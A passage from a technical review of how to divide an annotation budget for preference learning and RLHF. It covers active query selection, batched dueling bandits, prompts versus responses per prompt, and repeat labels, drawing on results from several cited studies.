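4. Refit and repeat until the budget runs out. The final policy chooses the response with the highest reward under the average of all the fitted weights.

The measure of uncertainty for a pair is

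$$b(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z} \qquad\qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

Here *z* is the difference between the two responses' embeddings, the sum runs over the pairs labeled so far, and λ is a small constant that keeps *H* invertible. Labeling one pair reduces the uncertainty of every pair whose responses differ in a similar way.

In the example, one label on an ordinary prompt reduces the uncertainty about all 9,999 of them. The dangerous request is then the most uncertain prompt, so APO picks it second, unless it already picked it first. If both labels are right, refitting to them gives exactly the correct weights, whereas random sampling got the dangerous request wrong even with a hundred labels.

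Das and colleagues prove that APO's shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks roughly as *d*√(κ/*T*). In their own counterexample, rewards can differ by so much that κ is about 100 million, which makes this bound too loose to be useful, although APO does far better than the bound.

APO gains very little from the verdicts. They affect its choice of pairs only through the factor *p*(1 − *p*), and the version that Das and colleagues built for language models drops that factor. This version calculates uncertainty only from the embeddings, which don't change while it collects labels, so it could choose every comparison before annotators judged any. Das and colleagues say that dropping the factor doesn't affect their theoretical result. The guarantee for the one-shot optimal design of Scheid and colleagues also shrinks as *d*/√*T*. In the worst case, then, the improvement over random sampling comes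 from examining the prompts and responses in advance, which a developer can do without splitting the budget into rounds.

The language-model version also has a weakness that optimal design avoids. It selects a whole batch of the most uncertain pairs before updating the uncertainties, so if the pool contains many near-copies of an unusual prompt, they can fill the batch even though one or two would have been enough.

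Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) proposed a different rule in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*. The rule estimates each response's Borda score, the probability that the response beats one drawn at random from the options. For every prompt, it calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the best available score, then picks the prompt where the two are furthest apart. It then compares the most promising response to that prompt with a random one. With linear rewards, the shortfall on the worst prompt again shrinks roughly as *d*/√*T*.

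Comparing against a random response simplifies the mathematics but wastes labels. Das and colleagues point out that annotators would almost always prefer the first response, so each label would carry little information. They also object to the assumption that rewards and Borda scores belong to the same class of smooth functions, which isn't true in general under the Bradley-Terry model. Mehta and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a random string of tokens is not language. For language models, they abandon the Borda score and estimate uncertainty from the policy.

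### Paying only when uncertain

Sometimes prompts arrive one at a time from users, and the developer can decide only whether to have each comparison labeled. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) request a label only if the uncertainty about a pair is above a threshold. Each label reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs, and because each response is described by *d* numbers, two responses can differ in only *d* independent ways. After enough labels, the uncertainty about a new pair can't exceed the threshold, so the total number of labels is bounded however many prompts arrive.

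With a suitable threshold, the regret is at most about *d*²/Δ and the number of labels at most about *d*²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap, across all prompts, between the best response and a worse one. If the algorithm used a label every time, its regret bound would grow as *d*√*T* and the number of labels as *T*.

If *d* is 100 and the smallest gap, Δ, is 0.1, the ceiling is a million labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. If Δ is 0.05, it is four million. For a language model there may be no ceiling, because two responses can differ by a single comma and have almost the same reward, which makes Δ practically zero. The developer also has to know Δ to set the threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values when it is unknown. For DPO they instead measure uncertainty by the size of the predicted reward difference, and they say their theory doesn't cover that version.

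### Wide uncertainty and close calls

These rules all collect labels where the uncertainty is widest. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this is inefficient if the developer wants to know which response is better. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.6 for another. The first estimate is much less precise, but its whole range, 0.5 to 3.5, lies above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second range runs from −0.4 to 0.8, so either response could be better.

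Standard design criteria would choose the first pair. Both G-optimal design, which Scheid and colleagues use, and D-optimal design, which reduces the overall volume of uncertainty about the reward weights, ignore whether the range includes zero. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and chooses the pair with the largest result for labeling. The first pair scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the second scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the algorithm chooses the second.

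The possible saving is large. Take ten comparisons that each test a different feature, so that a label on one says nothing about the rest. In nine of them the rewards differ by 1, and in the tenth they differ by 0.1. By the earlier calculation, a majority verdict is right 95% of the time after 11 labels on a clear comparison and about 1,080 on the close one. Uniform sampling has to give all ten the same number:

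| Plan | Labels on nine clear comparisons | Labels on the close comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9,720 | 1,080 | 10,800 |
| Adaptive | 99 | 1,080 | 1,179 |

The adaptive plan needs about a ninth as many labels, but it assumes the learner already knows which comparison is close. A real learner needs extra labels to find out. Zhao and Jun prove the same pattern in general. With *d* separate features and one small difference ε, a G-optimal rule takes about *d*/ε² labels and theirs takes about *d* + 1/ε². The absolute numbers in their theory are much higher. With a 5% chance of error, their confidence intervals could take about 57,000 labels to settle the close comparison.

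It is less clear whether the developer should try to settle the close comparison. The adaptive plan uses 92% of the labels on it, although a wrong choice would lose only 0.1 units of reward. Under Das and colleagues' measure of success, the reward lost on the worst prompt, the clear comparisons would come first. Zhao and Jun reply that this measure depends only on the top response. A reward model that identifies the best of three responses but confuses the other two would do perfectly on it, even though reinforcement learning uses the scores of all three. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the final policy, and the value of their method depends on the answer.

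Zhao and Jun's main guarantee is for a more elaborate algorithm and is the first in this setting to depend on the difficulty of the actual problem instead of the worst possible one. Difficulty means how much uncertainty remains about each pair, relative to the size of its reward difference, under the best division of labels. They also prove a lower bound on the labels needed by any method that finds the right answer with high probability on every problem. Apart from logarithms and constants, the main term in their label count is within a factor of about 2.8 of that bound if rewards differ by at most 3, and about 51 if they differ by up to 6.

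The guarantee requires annotators to label all the pairs again after the algorithm has chosen them. The algorithm then fits the final reward model to the new labels alone, because the formula for the confidence intervals holds only if the choice of pairs didn't depend on the labels used in the fit. This doubles the number of labels needed in the main phase. A simpler algorithm skips the second pass, but Zhao and Jun prove the simpler algorithm's advantage only for the special case of separate features.

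### How many rounds

Most bandit algorithms update after every comparison, but a developer who sends 10,000 comparisons to a vendor must choose them all before seeing any results. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) studies this restriction. The learner has *K* options, *T* comparisons and at most *B* batches. It chooses all the comparisons in a batch, receives the verdicts together, and then plans the next batch.

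Their simplest algorithm compares every pair of surviving options the same number of times in each batch. It drops an option if another beats it by more than chance could plausibly explain. The number of comparisons per pair grows by a factor of *T*^(1/*B*) from one batch to the next, so early batches remove the obvious losers cheaply and later ones concentrate on close calls. The expected regret is at most

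$$\frac{3K^2\, T^{1/B} \log(6TK^2B)}{\varepsilon_{\min}}$$

where ε_min is the smallest nonzero amount by which the best option's win rate against another option exceeds one half. Apart from logarithms, *T*^(1/*B*) is the price of working in batches:

| Batches | Factor for 1,000,000 comparisons | Factor for 60,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 245 |
| 3 | 100 | 39 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 14 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
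| 20 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The factor measures how far a batch can overshoot the number of comparisons needed. Suppose it takes 150 comparisons to identify a bad option. With a budget of a million comparisons and three batches, the learner compares each pair 100 times in the first batch, which isn't enough, and 10,000 times in the second. It therefore uses 10,100 comparisons when 150 would have been enough. With 20 batches, the number per pair roughly doubles each time, and the learner eliminates the option after about 500.

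This is why about log *T* batches recover most of the benefit of full adaptivity. If *T* is a million, its natural logarithm is 13.8, and with that many batches each one is about 2.7 times as large as the one before. The learner can then use only a small multiple of the comparisons it needed before it can change course. Going from two batches to three reduces the growth factor from 1,000 to 100, but doubling the number from 14 to 28 reduces it only from 2.7 to 1.6.

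The factors are better for comparing schedules than for predicting regret. With a million comparisons, ten options, a smallest margin of ten percentage points and six batches, the bound allows a regret of about 660,000. The actual regret can't exceed 500,000, even if the learner always chooses badly.

Some dependence on *T*^(1/*B*) is unavoidable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with *B* batches there is a problem on which its regret is at least of the order of

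$$\frac{K\, T^{1/B}}{B^2\, \varepsilon_{\min}}$$

For a million comparisons, *T*^(1/*B*)/*B*² is 250 with two batches, 11 with three and 0.3 with six. The theory is therefore a strong reason to avoid two batches and a weaker reason to avoid three. It doesn't prove that a developer already using six batches would gain much from adding more.

The simplest algorithm compares all surviving pairs, which takes many comparisons when many options survive. In their other paper, Agarwal and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by identifying a likely winner early and using it as the opponent for the options it seems to beat. Any option it hasn't clearly beaten is still compared with all the others, so a second-best option that leads by luck is soon replaced. They assume a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. With about log *T* batches, the part of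 the regret that grows with *T* matches that of the best fully sequential methods, up to a constant factor.

They also tested the algorithm on six datasets, with 6 to 30 options and up to a million comparisons. They simulated the verdicts using win rates estimated from real data, including sushi preferences and Irish election ballots. With about log *T* batches, the algorithm did about as well as RUCB, a well-known sequential method, on five of the six datasets. With six more batches, it beat RUCB on all six.

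Other results suggest that even fewer rounds can be enough. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) reviews algorithms for ordinary contextual bandits, where the learner sees rewards instead of comparisons. If contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, some of these algorithms achieve the best possible worst-case regret with about log log *T* updates, or roughly three to five for a million trials. This target is easier to meet because worst-case regret grows as √*T* even for the best learner. The log *T* result concerns problems with clear gaps between options, where a learner that updates after every trial can keep regret far below √*T*, so updating less often can increase regret by more.

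Zhao and Jun's main algorithm also uses few rounds. Each round aims to resolve reward differences half as large as the round before. If the smallest difference in the pool is 0.1, the algorithm runs a warm-up, then six rounds, then the second pass of labels.

### From bandits to language models

These theorems simplify language-model training in several ways. The easiest assumption to question is that rewards are a weighted sum of fixed numbers. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* that this doesn't hold for language-model alignment. They replace the weighted sum with a neural network and choose prompts in much the same way as Das and colleagues. For each prompt, they compare the response that currently looks best with another that might be better.

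They prove that the shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks as √(*d̃*/*T*), where the "effective dimension" *d̃* measures how many independent features the network would have to learn. Because *d̃* is calculated from all the pairs available during the run, it can grow as the run gets longer. The guarantee is useful only if *d̃* grows more slowly than the number of labels, *T*. Neither version handles embeddings that change. If the developer takes the embeddings from the policy and then retrains it, the old uncertainties no longer describe the new model.

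The assumption of a fixed set of options is a bigger problem. Classical dueling-bandit algorithms suit a small number of options, and *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that their regret can grow without limit as the number increases. A language model has too many possible responses for a learner to eliminate them one by one. The variety in each round's new pairs usually comes only from the policy's own randomness, according to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025). If the policy never produces a certain kind of good answer, annotators can't vote for it. *AERO* (2026) restores a short list of options by sampling 20 responses to each prompt from the latest policy. This makes the calculation manageable, but the learner still sees only responses the policy can already write.

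New options can also reverse the advice about batch sizes. In a batched dueling bandit, batches grow because later decisions are harder. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a learner whose policy generates the responses, and its most efficient schedule starts with large batches that shrink. A poor policy rarely produces responses like those of the best policy, so the learner needs many comparisons to learn about them. As the policy improves, its responses become more relevant and each batch can be smaller. A final batch, which can be large, then provides the required precision. The number of rounds before that batch depends on the logarithm of how far the policy starts from its target, not on the required precision.

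This suggests choosing the number of rounds based on how much the policy still has to change. If the policy is already close to its target, a developer can gain extra precision by making the last batch bigger. The result assumes that a model with the right form can represent people's preferences and those preferences stay the same throughout.

Preferences may change, especially if a developer rewrites the annotation guidelines or hires new annotators between rounds. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) study a learner whose preference feedback can change in the most harmful way possible. They prove that the best achievable regret grows as *T*^(2/3), whereas √*T* is typical when preferences are stable. Over a million trials, the difference is a factor of ten. Changing preferences may not explain the whole difference, because their setting also measures loss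 by Borda scores and lets each pair affect what the learner sees next.

Even stable preferences may not produce a winner. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce these preferences, and there is no Condorcet winner for an algorithm to find. Saha and Krishnamurthy instead ask the learner to find a mixture of options that no other mixture beats on average. With *K* options and linear preferences, their regret grows as √(*KdT*), which is again of little use for a model with countless possible responses.

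Bandit theory treats updates as free. Suppose each round of retraining and safety testing costs as much as 40 annotator hours, out of a budget of 1,000. Six rounds would leave 760 hours for labeling, and fourteen would leave 440. At a minute per label, fourteen rounds would yield 19,200 fewer labels than six, a 42% reduction.

A developer doesn't have to retrain the policy every time new verdicts arrive, though. A batch in the bandit sense only requires refitting the reward estimates and choosing the next comparisons, which takes very little computation if the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed embeddings. The developer could send out several small batches between policy versions, using each to settle close comparisons and find neglected kinds of prompt. Retraining is necessary only when annotators need to see responses that the current policy can't produce.

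## Experiments on more prompts versus more responses per prompt

The two-stage rule is only a rough guide to training a reward model, so researchers have also compared different divisions by experiment. Four studies from 2024 seem to contradict each other, with two favouring more responses per prompt and two favouring more prompts. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers decided how much of the budget each response used. They had to make that decision because they didn't pay people for the labels in these tests, but used reward models, language models or checks of whether an answer was correct.

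### Longer rankings on half the prompts

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, held the number of ranked responses constant. They took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset with two responses per prompt and added two more, using Curie, a version of GPT-3, and Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. A reward model then scored all four, and its ranking replaced the human verdicts. A budget of 48,000 responses could cover 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three or 12,000 with four.

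They trained two small open models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their main method was Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which trains the model to give the top-ranked response a higher probability than all the others, then sets that response aside and repeats the step with the rest. PRO also trains the model to imitate the top-ranked response. A second reward model scored the trained models' responses.

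| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Pairs in the rankings | OPT-1.3B score | LLaMA-7B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 24,000 | 53.78 | 55.16 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 48,000 | 54.67 | 55.89 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 72,000 | 55.30 | 57.50 |

Longer rankings did better on both models. With an eighth of the data, four responses on each of 1,500 prompts still beat two on each of 3,000 by about two points.

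The same figures show that extra responses raised the score more when added to existing prompts than when used for new ones. Suppose a developer has 12,000 prompts with two responses each and can afford 24,000 more responses. On LLaMA-7B, using them for 12,000 new prompts raised the score by 0.63 points, while adding two to each existing prompt raised it by 2.97. On OPT-1.3B, the gains were 1.00 and 2.52.

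The LLaMA-7B figures are noisy because the researchers trained that model only once on each dataset. With four responses per prompt, its score fell from 57.50 to 56.42 when the number of prompts rose from 12,000 to 16,000. Extra prompts are unlikely to lower the score that much, so chance can probably move a score by about a point, nearly half of the 2.34-point gain from longer rankings. The OPT-1.3B gain of 1.52 points is smaller but more trustworthy, because the researchers used three random seeds.

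### What a ranking costs

All three plans use 48,000 responses, but the plan with four responses per prompt contains three times as many pairs as the plan with two. An annotator can sort four responses by comparing at most five of the six pairs. For 12,000 prompts, that is still up to 60,000 comparisons, against 24,000 for the two-response plan.

How much longer this takes depends on how well annotators remember what they have read. Suppose an annotator takes 25 seconds to read a response and 10 seconds to choose between two.

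| Assumption | 24,000 prompts, two responses | 12,000 prompts, four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators read each response once | 400 hours | 500 hours |
| They read each response once, and each prompt takes a minute to prepare | 800 hours | 700 hours |
| They reread both responses for every comparison, and prompts are free | 400 hours | 1,000 hours |

The plan that performed better in Song and colleagues' experiment could therefore cost slightly less than the other plan or two and a half times as much. The first two rows probably fit short answers better, and the third row long ones.

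Their results also allow a comparison at equal numbers of pairs. For example, 2,000 prompts with four responses, at six pairs each, provide as many pairs as 12,000 prompts with two. Three such matches are possible:

| Pairs | Plan with more prompts | Plan with longer rankings | OPT-1.3B scores | LLaMA-7B scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 3,000 prompts, 3 responses | 1,500 prompts, 4 responses | 53.28 and 52.28 | 56.05 and 55.25 |
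| 12,000 | 12,000 prompts, 2 responses | 2,000 prompts, 4 responses | 52.78 and 52.54 | 54.53 and 55.88 |
| 72,000 | 24,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses | 55.51 and 55.30 | 56.26 and 57.50 |

Each cell lists the score for the plan with more prompts first. That plan was ahead every time on OPT-1.3B, though twice by less than a quarter of a point. On LLaMA-7B, longer rankings were ahead in two of three matches. When the budget is counted in pairs, longer rankings lose their clear advantage, but more prompts don't gain one either.

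The match at 12,000 pairs is the most interesting result for a developer who pays for reading time. The longer rankings involve 8,000 responses and the shorter ones 24,000, so an annotator who reads each response once would read a third as much with the longer rankings and produce a dataset that is about as good.

### Better examples and more varied sources

Part of the gain from longer rankings does not come from comparing responses. Song and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the top response and ignores the rest. Going from 24,000 prompts with two responses each to 12,000 with four each raised LLaMA-7B's score by 1.50 points and OPT-1.3B's by 2.43, a larger gain than OPT-1.3B made with PRO.

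Longer rankings give the model better examples to copy, because the best of four responses is usually better than the best of two. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03. A developer who uses the labels only to train a separate reward model can't count on this part of the gain.

The prompts in the experiment may also have been too similar for extra ones to add much. Song and colleagues measured the variety of a set of *m* prompts as

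$$d = r\sqrt{m}$$

where *r* is the share of two-token sequences left after removing repeats. For the set of 12,000 prompts, *d* was 18.86, which means that *r* was only about 17%. OPT-1.3B's scores rose roughly in a straight line with *d*, for sets of 1,500 to 36,000 prompts. Because of the square root, doubling the number of prompts increases *d* by at most 41%. The researchers then built a set of 12,000 by adding 6,000 prompts chosen for low overlap with existing ones. With PRO, it beat a random set of the same size by 0.07 to 0.64 points, depending on the length of the rankings. That is a small gain, but choosing the prompts this way required no extra labels.

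However, the added responses came from different models than the original ones, and later experiments suggest that this matters. *DCRM* (2025) reports that increasing the pool from five to eight responses per prompt raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's main benchmark score only from 22.41 to 23.35. All the responses came from one model, which probably limited their variety. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), using responses from the five largest and five smallest models worked about as well as using all 30 models, while using only the 15 largest worked substantially worse. A third or fourth response is therefore likely to be more useful if it comes from a different kind of model.

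In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 5 to 200 responses per prompt from four models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and scored them with a reward model. When they used the usual method of training with DPO on the best and worst response to each prompt, sampling more responses did not steadily improve the model and often made it worse. The worst of 200 responses can be so bad that the model learns little by avoiding it.

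Xiao and colleagues fixed this by using the worst of five random responses as the rejected one and the best of all the samples as the preferred one. More samples then improved performance, up to a point. The gains have to slow down because, on a bell curve, the best of five is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 200 is only 2.75 above it. The method is practical for a reward model but not for people. At 25 seconds per response, a person would need 83 minutes to read 200 responses to one prompt and produce a single training pair.

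### New pairs of old responses

The Tülu 3 paper, which describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, appears to reach the opposite conclusion to Song and colleagues. The Tülu 3 team trained 8-billion-parameter models with DPO on labels from language models, and performance improved on several benchmarks as they added unique prompts. They also expanded the UltraFeedback dataset, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, by combining the responses into more pairs without adding prompts. Growing the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 left average performance about the same, with slight drops on three of the benchmarks.

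Four responses form six pairs, so 64,000 prompts can provide at most 384,000 pairs. The largest dataset used nearly all of them. Every version drew on the same 256,000 responses and the same ratings, so all of them required the same amount of annotation. The experiment shows that forming more pairs from existing ratings doesn't help much, but it doesn't test whether collecting new responses would help.

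The small benefit of the extra pairs is also easy to explain. In the developers' standard method, the highest-rated response is the preferred one, so one pair per prompt already shows the model the best of the four responses. Of the six possible pairs, three leave that response out and train the model to prefer the second- or third-best response to a worse one. Pairs that are close in quality can also work poorly for DPO. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs where the preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean. The model's length-corrected win rate was 34.63% when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean and 48.18% when it was two standard deviations below.

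Song and colleagues' longer rankings also contained extra pairs, but those pairs came with new responses, which gave the model better examples. The two findings are compatible because adding new responses to an old prompt can be useful even if comparing the same responses in new pairs is not.

The Tülu 3 result on unique prompts is weaker evidence than it seems. Each new prompt came with new responses and new ratings, so the larger datasets also cost more. A fair test would have spent the same amount on extra responses to the existing prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), a later report from the same institute, says that DPO performance doesn't rise steadily with more data. Its developers therefore tuned the size of the dataset, starting from a strong baseline of 100,000 examples. They also found that a larger share of coding prompts made the model worse at coding. The 2024 finding is best read as describing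 the datasets of that time, not as a general rule.

### Correct answers instead of preferences

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test that favours more prompts. They trained reward models on up to 11,000 maths questions, with each solution labelled correct or incorrect. In the first series, they used all the questions and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the second, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the set. The smallest dataset in each series had 55,000 labels, from 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each in the first and 1,375 questions with 40 each in the second.

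They then used each reward model for best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model generates *n* responses and the reward model picks one. The language model GLM4-9B-chat generated solutions to questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. For the same number of labels, training the reward model on more questions always worked better than training it on more solutions per question. The gap was wider when the reward model chose from 64 solutions than from 4.

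This result differs from Song and colleagues' partly because labels count differently against the budget. Each maths solution gets its own label, so a question with 40 solutions has eight times as many labels as one with 5. If the budget counts only responses, however, the extra pairs from a longer ranking don't count against it.

Hou and colleagues also tested a much bigger shift away from prompts. If the variance ratio is 4, as in the earlier example of the two-stage rule, and each response counts as one judgment, going from 24,000 prompts with two responses each to 12,000 with four makes the variance of the overall average a third larger. Going from 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each to 1,375 with 40 makes it almost five times as large. A developer could therefore reasonably prefer four responses per prompt to two but consider forty far too many.

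The advice changes if the labels are free. A program can often check a solution against a known answer, so the budget goes to finding questions and generating solutions. Hou and colleagues found that more solutions improved the reward model when the number of questions was fixed. A developer who has run out of good questions should therefore generate more solutions to each. This doesn't carry over directly to open-ended requests, because they have no known answer and a person has to read each response.

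Reinforcement learning can also use correctness as the reward directly, without a reward model. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide computing time in this setting. They trained three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 hours on H200 chips. The total number of attempts is

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

where *B*ₚ is the number of problems per update, *n* is the number of attempts per problem and *M* is the number of updates. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. In one set of runs with 32 problems per update, the best number stopped at 512, although the researchers tried up to 2,048. When they fixed the total number of attempts per update, small budgets favoured more problems and large budgets favoured more attempts.

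Extra attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems, which it could already solve some of the time, and helped it find rare correct solutions to hard ones. Tang and colleagues' bound favours one response per prompt at equal cost, but it doesn't describe how quickly a policy learns, so the two results don't contradict each other. Neither result accounts for human reading time.

### Testing a reward model is a different job

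In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that more responses per prompt can help, but they studied test data rather than training data. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with held-out labels. The researchers wanted to know which kind of test set best predicts the quality of a policy trained with that reward model.

They simulated the whole process:

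1. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each.
2. They treated one as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies, then repeated this with each of the ten in turn.
3. They measured how accurately each copy reproduced the true verdicts on a test set.
4. They optimised a policy using the copy and measured how much of the possible improvement it missed.
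5. They calculated the correlation between the copy's accuracy and the policy's loss. A better test set gives a stronger correlation.

They optimised the policy with best-of-*n* selection and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. With two responses per prompt, the correlation was 0.635 for best-of-*n* and 0.642 for PPO. With five, it was 0.656 and 0.671. These gains are small, and the five-response test sets also contained more responses.

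Wen and colleagues therefore ran two fairer comparisons. With the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They then fixed the number of pairwise comparisons. A sorting algorithm ranked the responses using noisy simulated judgments, and the extra comparisons needed for longer rankings counted toward the fixed total. More responses per prompt still helped for best-of-*n*, with quickly diminishing returns, but had no significant advantage for PPO.

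This is useful for dividing the testing part of a budget, but not for dividing training labels. A test set only has to distinguish good reward models from bad ones, which is easier with several responses to the same prompt. Training data also has to help the model learn about subjects it hasn't seen, so new prompts have additional value.

### From a better reward model to a better policy

A more accurate reward model may not produce a better final policy. Hou and colleagues tested their maths reward models only by best-of-*n* selection. In separate PPO experiments, they varied how many responses the policy generated per prompt. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of responses from 1 to 4. Increasing it from 4 to 16 raised the average score on five benchmarks from 52.3 to 53.0 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and from 53.5 to 53.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one.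 On AlignBench, a test of general preferences, performance dropped significantly with 16 responses.

Adding more prompts also eventually stopped helping. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for PPO. Performance on maths and coding rose quickly at first and then levelled off, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw the same problem at ByteDance with far more prompts and larger models (about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters). Adding five million new prompts to the original million brought no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's response above the reference response, but when the researchers read samples, they found that many of these responses were worse. They got better results when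 they added only the lowest-scoring tenth of the prompts to the original set and focused on maths and coding early in training.

These prompts were for reinforcement learning and needed no new human labels, so their failure doesn't mean that labelled prompts are worthless. If anything, it suggests that a developer with plenty of unlabelled prompts and an unreliable reward model should spend money on better labels before collecting more prompts.

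Which prompts are used can also matter more than how many. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment that used a reward model to measure how much predicted preferences varied between responses to each prompt in a human-labelled dataset. Training on the 10% of prompts with the most variation produced a better model than training on the full set. The labels already existed, so the selection reduced the training data but not the annotation costs, though a developer could make the same selection before paying annotators.

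### How much the division can matter

For large budgets, even a poor division may cost little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They collected 300 separate pairs on each prompt and increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, which gave 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement that each reward model could produce closely followed the formula

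$$\text{improvement} = a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *a* and *b* are constants. This function flattens quickly. According to the formula, doubling the number of comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 adds only about a tenth as much as the whole increase from 600 to 300,000. A plan that wasted half of its 300,000 comparisons would therefore lose little, at least on average quality.

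Every prompt had the same number of comparisons, so the experiment can't show which division is better. In the accompanying theory, the arrangement of comparisons hardly matters. Aouad and colleagues prove that comparing every pair in a small group of responses can achieve nearly the best possible rate of improvement. With 300,000 comparisons, the group would contain about 775 responses, compared with 600,000 if each response appeared in only one pair. For very large datasets, the small group's guaranteed improvement is within a factor of about 1.4 of the theoretical maximum.

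However, the theory assumes that a label on one response gives no information about any response outside the dataset. Real reward models depend on generalising from labelled responses to new ones, which is the main reason to cover more prompts. The theory therefore supports the claim that returns diminish more strongly than the claim that a developer can ignore variety.

### The best division for each kind of cost

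The answer depends on what the developer runs out of first.

| What limits the budget | Better use of it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading responses, when annotators rank several at once | Three or four varied responses on fewer prompts | Moderate: consistent across two small models, but with simulated labels |
| Separate pairwise comparisons | No clear winner; more prompts had a slight edge on the model with repeated runs | Weak: three matched comparisons on two models |
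| Correctness labels | More questions | Good for maths reward models, untested here for the final policy |
| Prompts that are expensive to write | More responses to each prompt, preferably from different models | Good for small numbers of responses |
| Number of training pairs, with no new responses or ratings | Little to gain from re-pairing | Good for DPO |
| Computing time for reinforcement learning | Several responses per prompt, and more as the budget grows | Good for correctness rewards, weaker for preferences |

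When annotators judge one pair at a time, using more prompts is the safer choice if prompts are easy to get. The matched comparisons show no reliable loss from using more prompts, and doing so reduces the risk of missing a whole type of request. When annotators rank short responses side by side, a third or fourth response can be worth the extra reading. The evidence doesn't support asking people to rank many more than that, because each additional response adds less and gives annotators more to remember.

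*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine-generated preference data at equal dollar cost. Machine-generated data achieved high win rates for $200 to $400. On helpfulness, human data caught up only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and on summarisation it didn't catch up at any budget tested. When simulated annotators make labels almost free, a well-written prompt becomes relatively more expensive, so the two-stage rule favours more responses per prompt. A developer who copies that division for human annotators could pay them to read many responses that add very little.

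## Experiments on repeat labels and richer judgments

In theory, a developer who can prepare comparisons cheaply should buy one label for each and spend the rest of the money on new comparisons. The experiments mostly support this. But the theory treats disagreement between annotators as error, and people often disagree because they want different things. A developer with only one label per comparison can't tell whether it reflects a mistake or a different preference.

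### One rating on more items

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reports a fixed-budget test at Google on ranking machine translation systems by quality. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a formula converted the errors into a score. Three translators rated each system's version of each document. The data covered 181 documents, 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems.

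The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings. For the same total number of ratings, a study could use one rating per translation, or two per translation on half as many documents. They ran 100 simulated studies of each kind and size, and calculated how often all the significant differences in one study went in the same direction in another. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more repeatable in both languages.

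Agreement between the translators helps explain this. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When two translators ranked the German systems on a single document, their average tau was 0.40, but across all the documents they shared, it was 0.69. For Chinese, it rose from 0.29 to 0.85. Much of the disagreement therefore averaged out across documents without second ratings.

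The two-stage formula predicts the same result. If documents are free and the total number of ratings is fixed, a second rating per translation doubles the document part of the variance and leaves the rater part unchanged. The formula assumes independent errors, and some translators are consistently harsher than others, but the experiment suggests that the prediction still holds.

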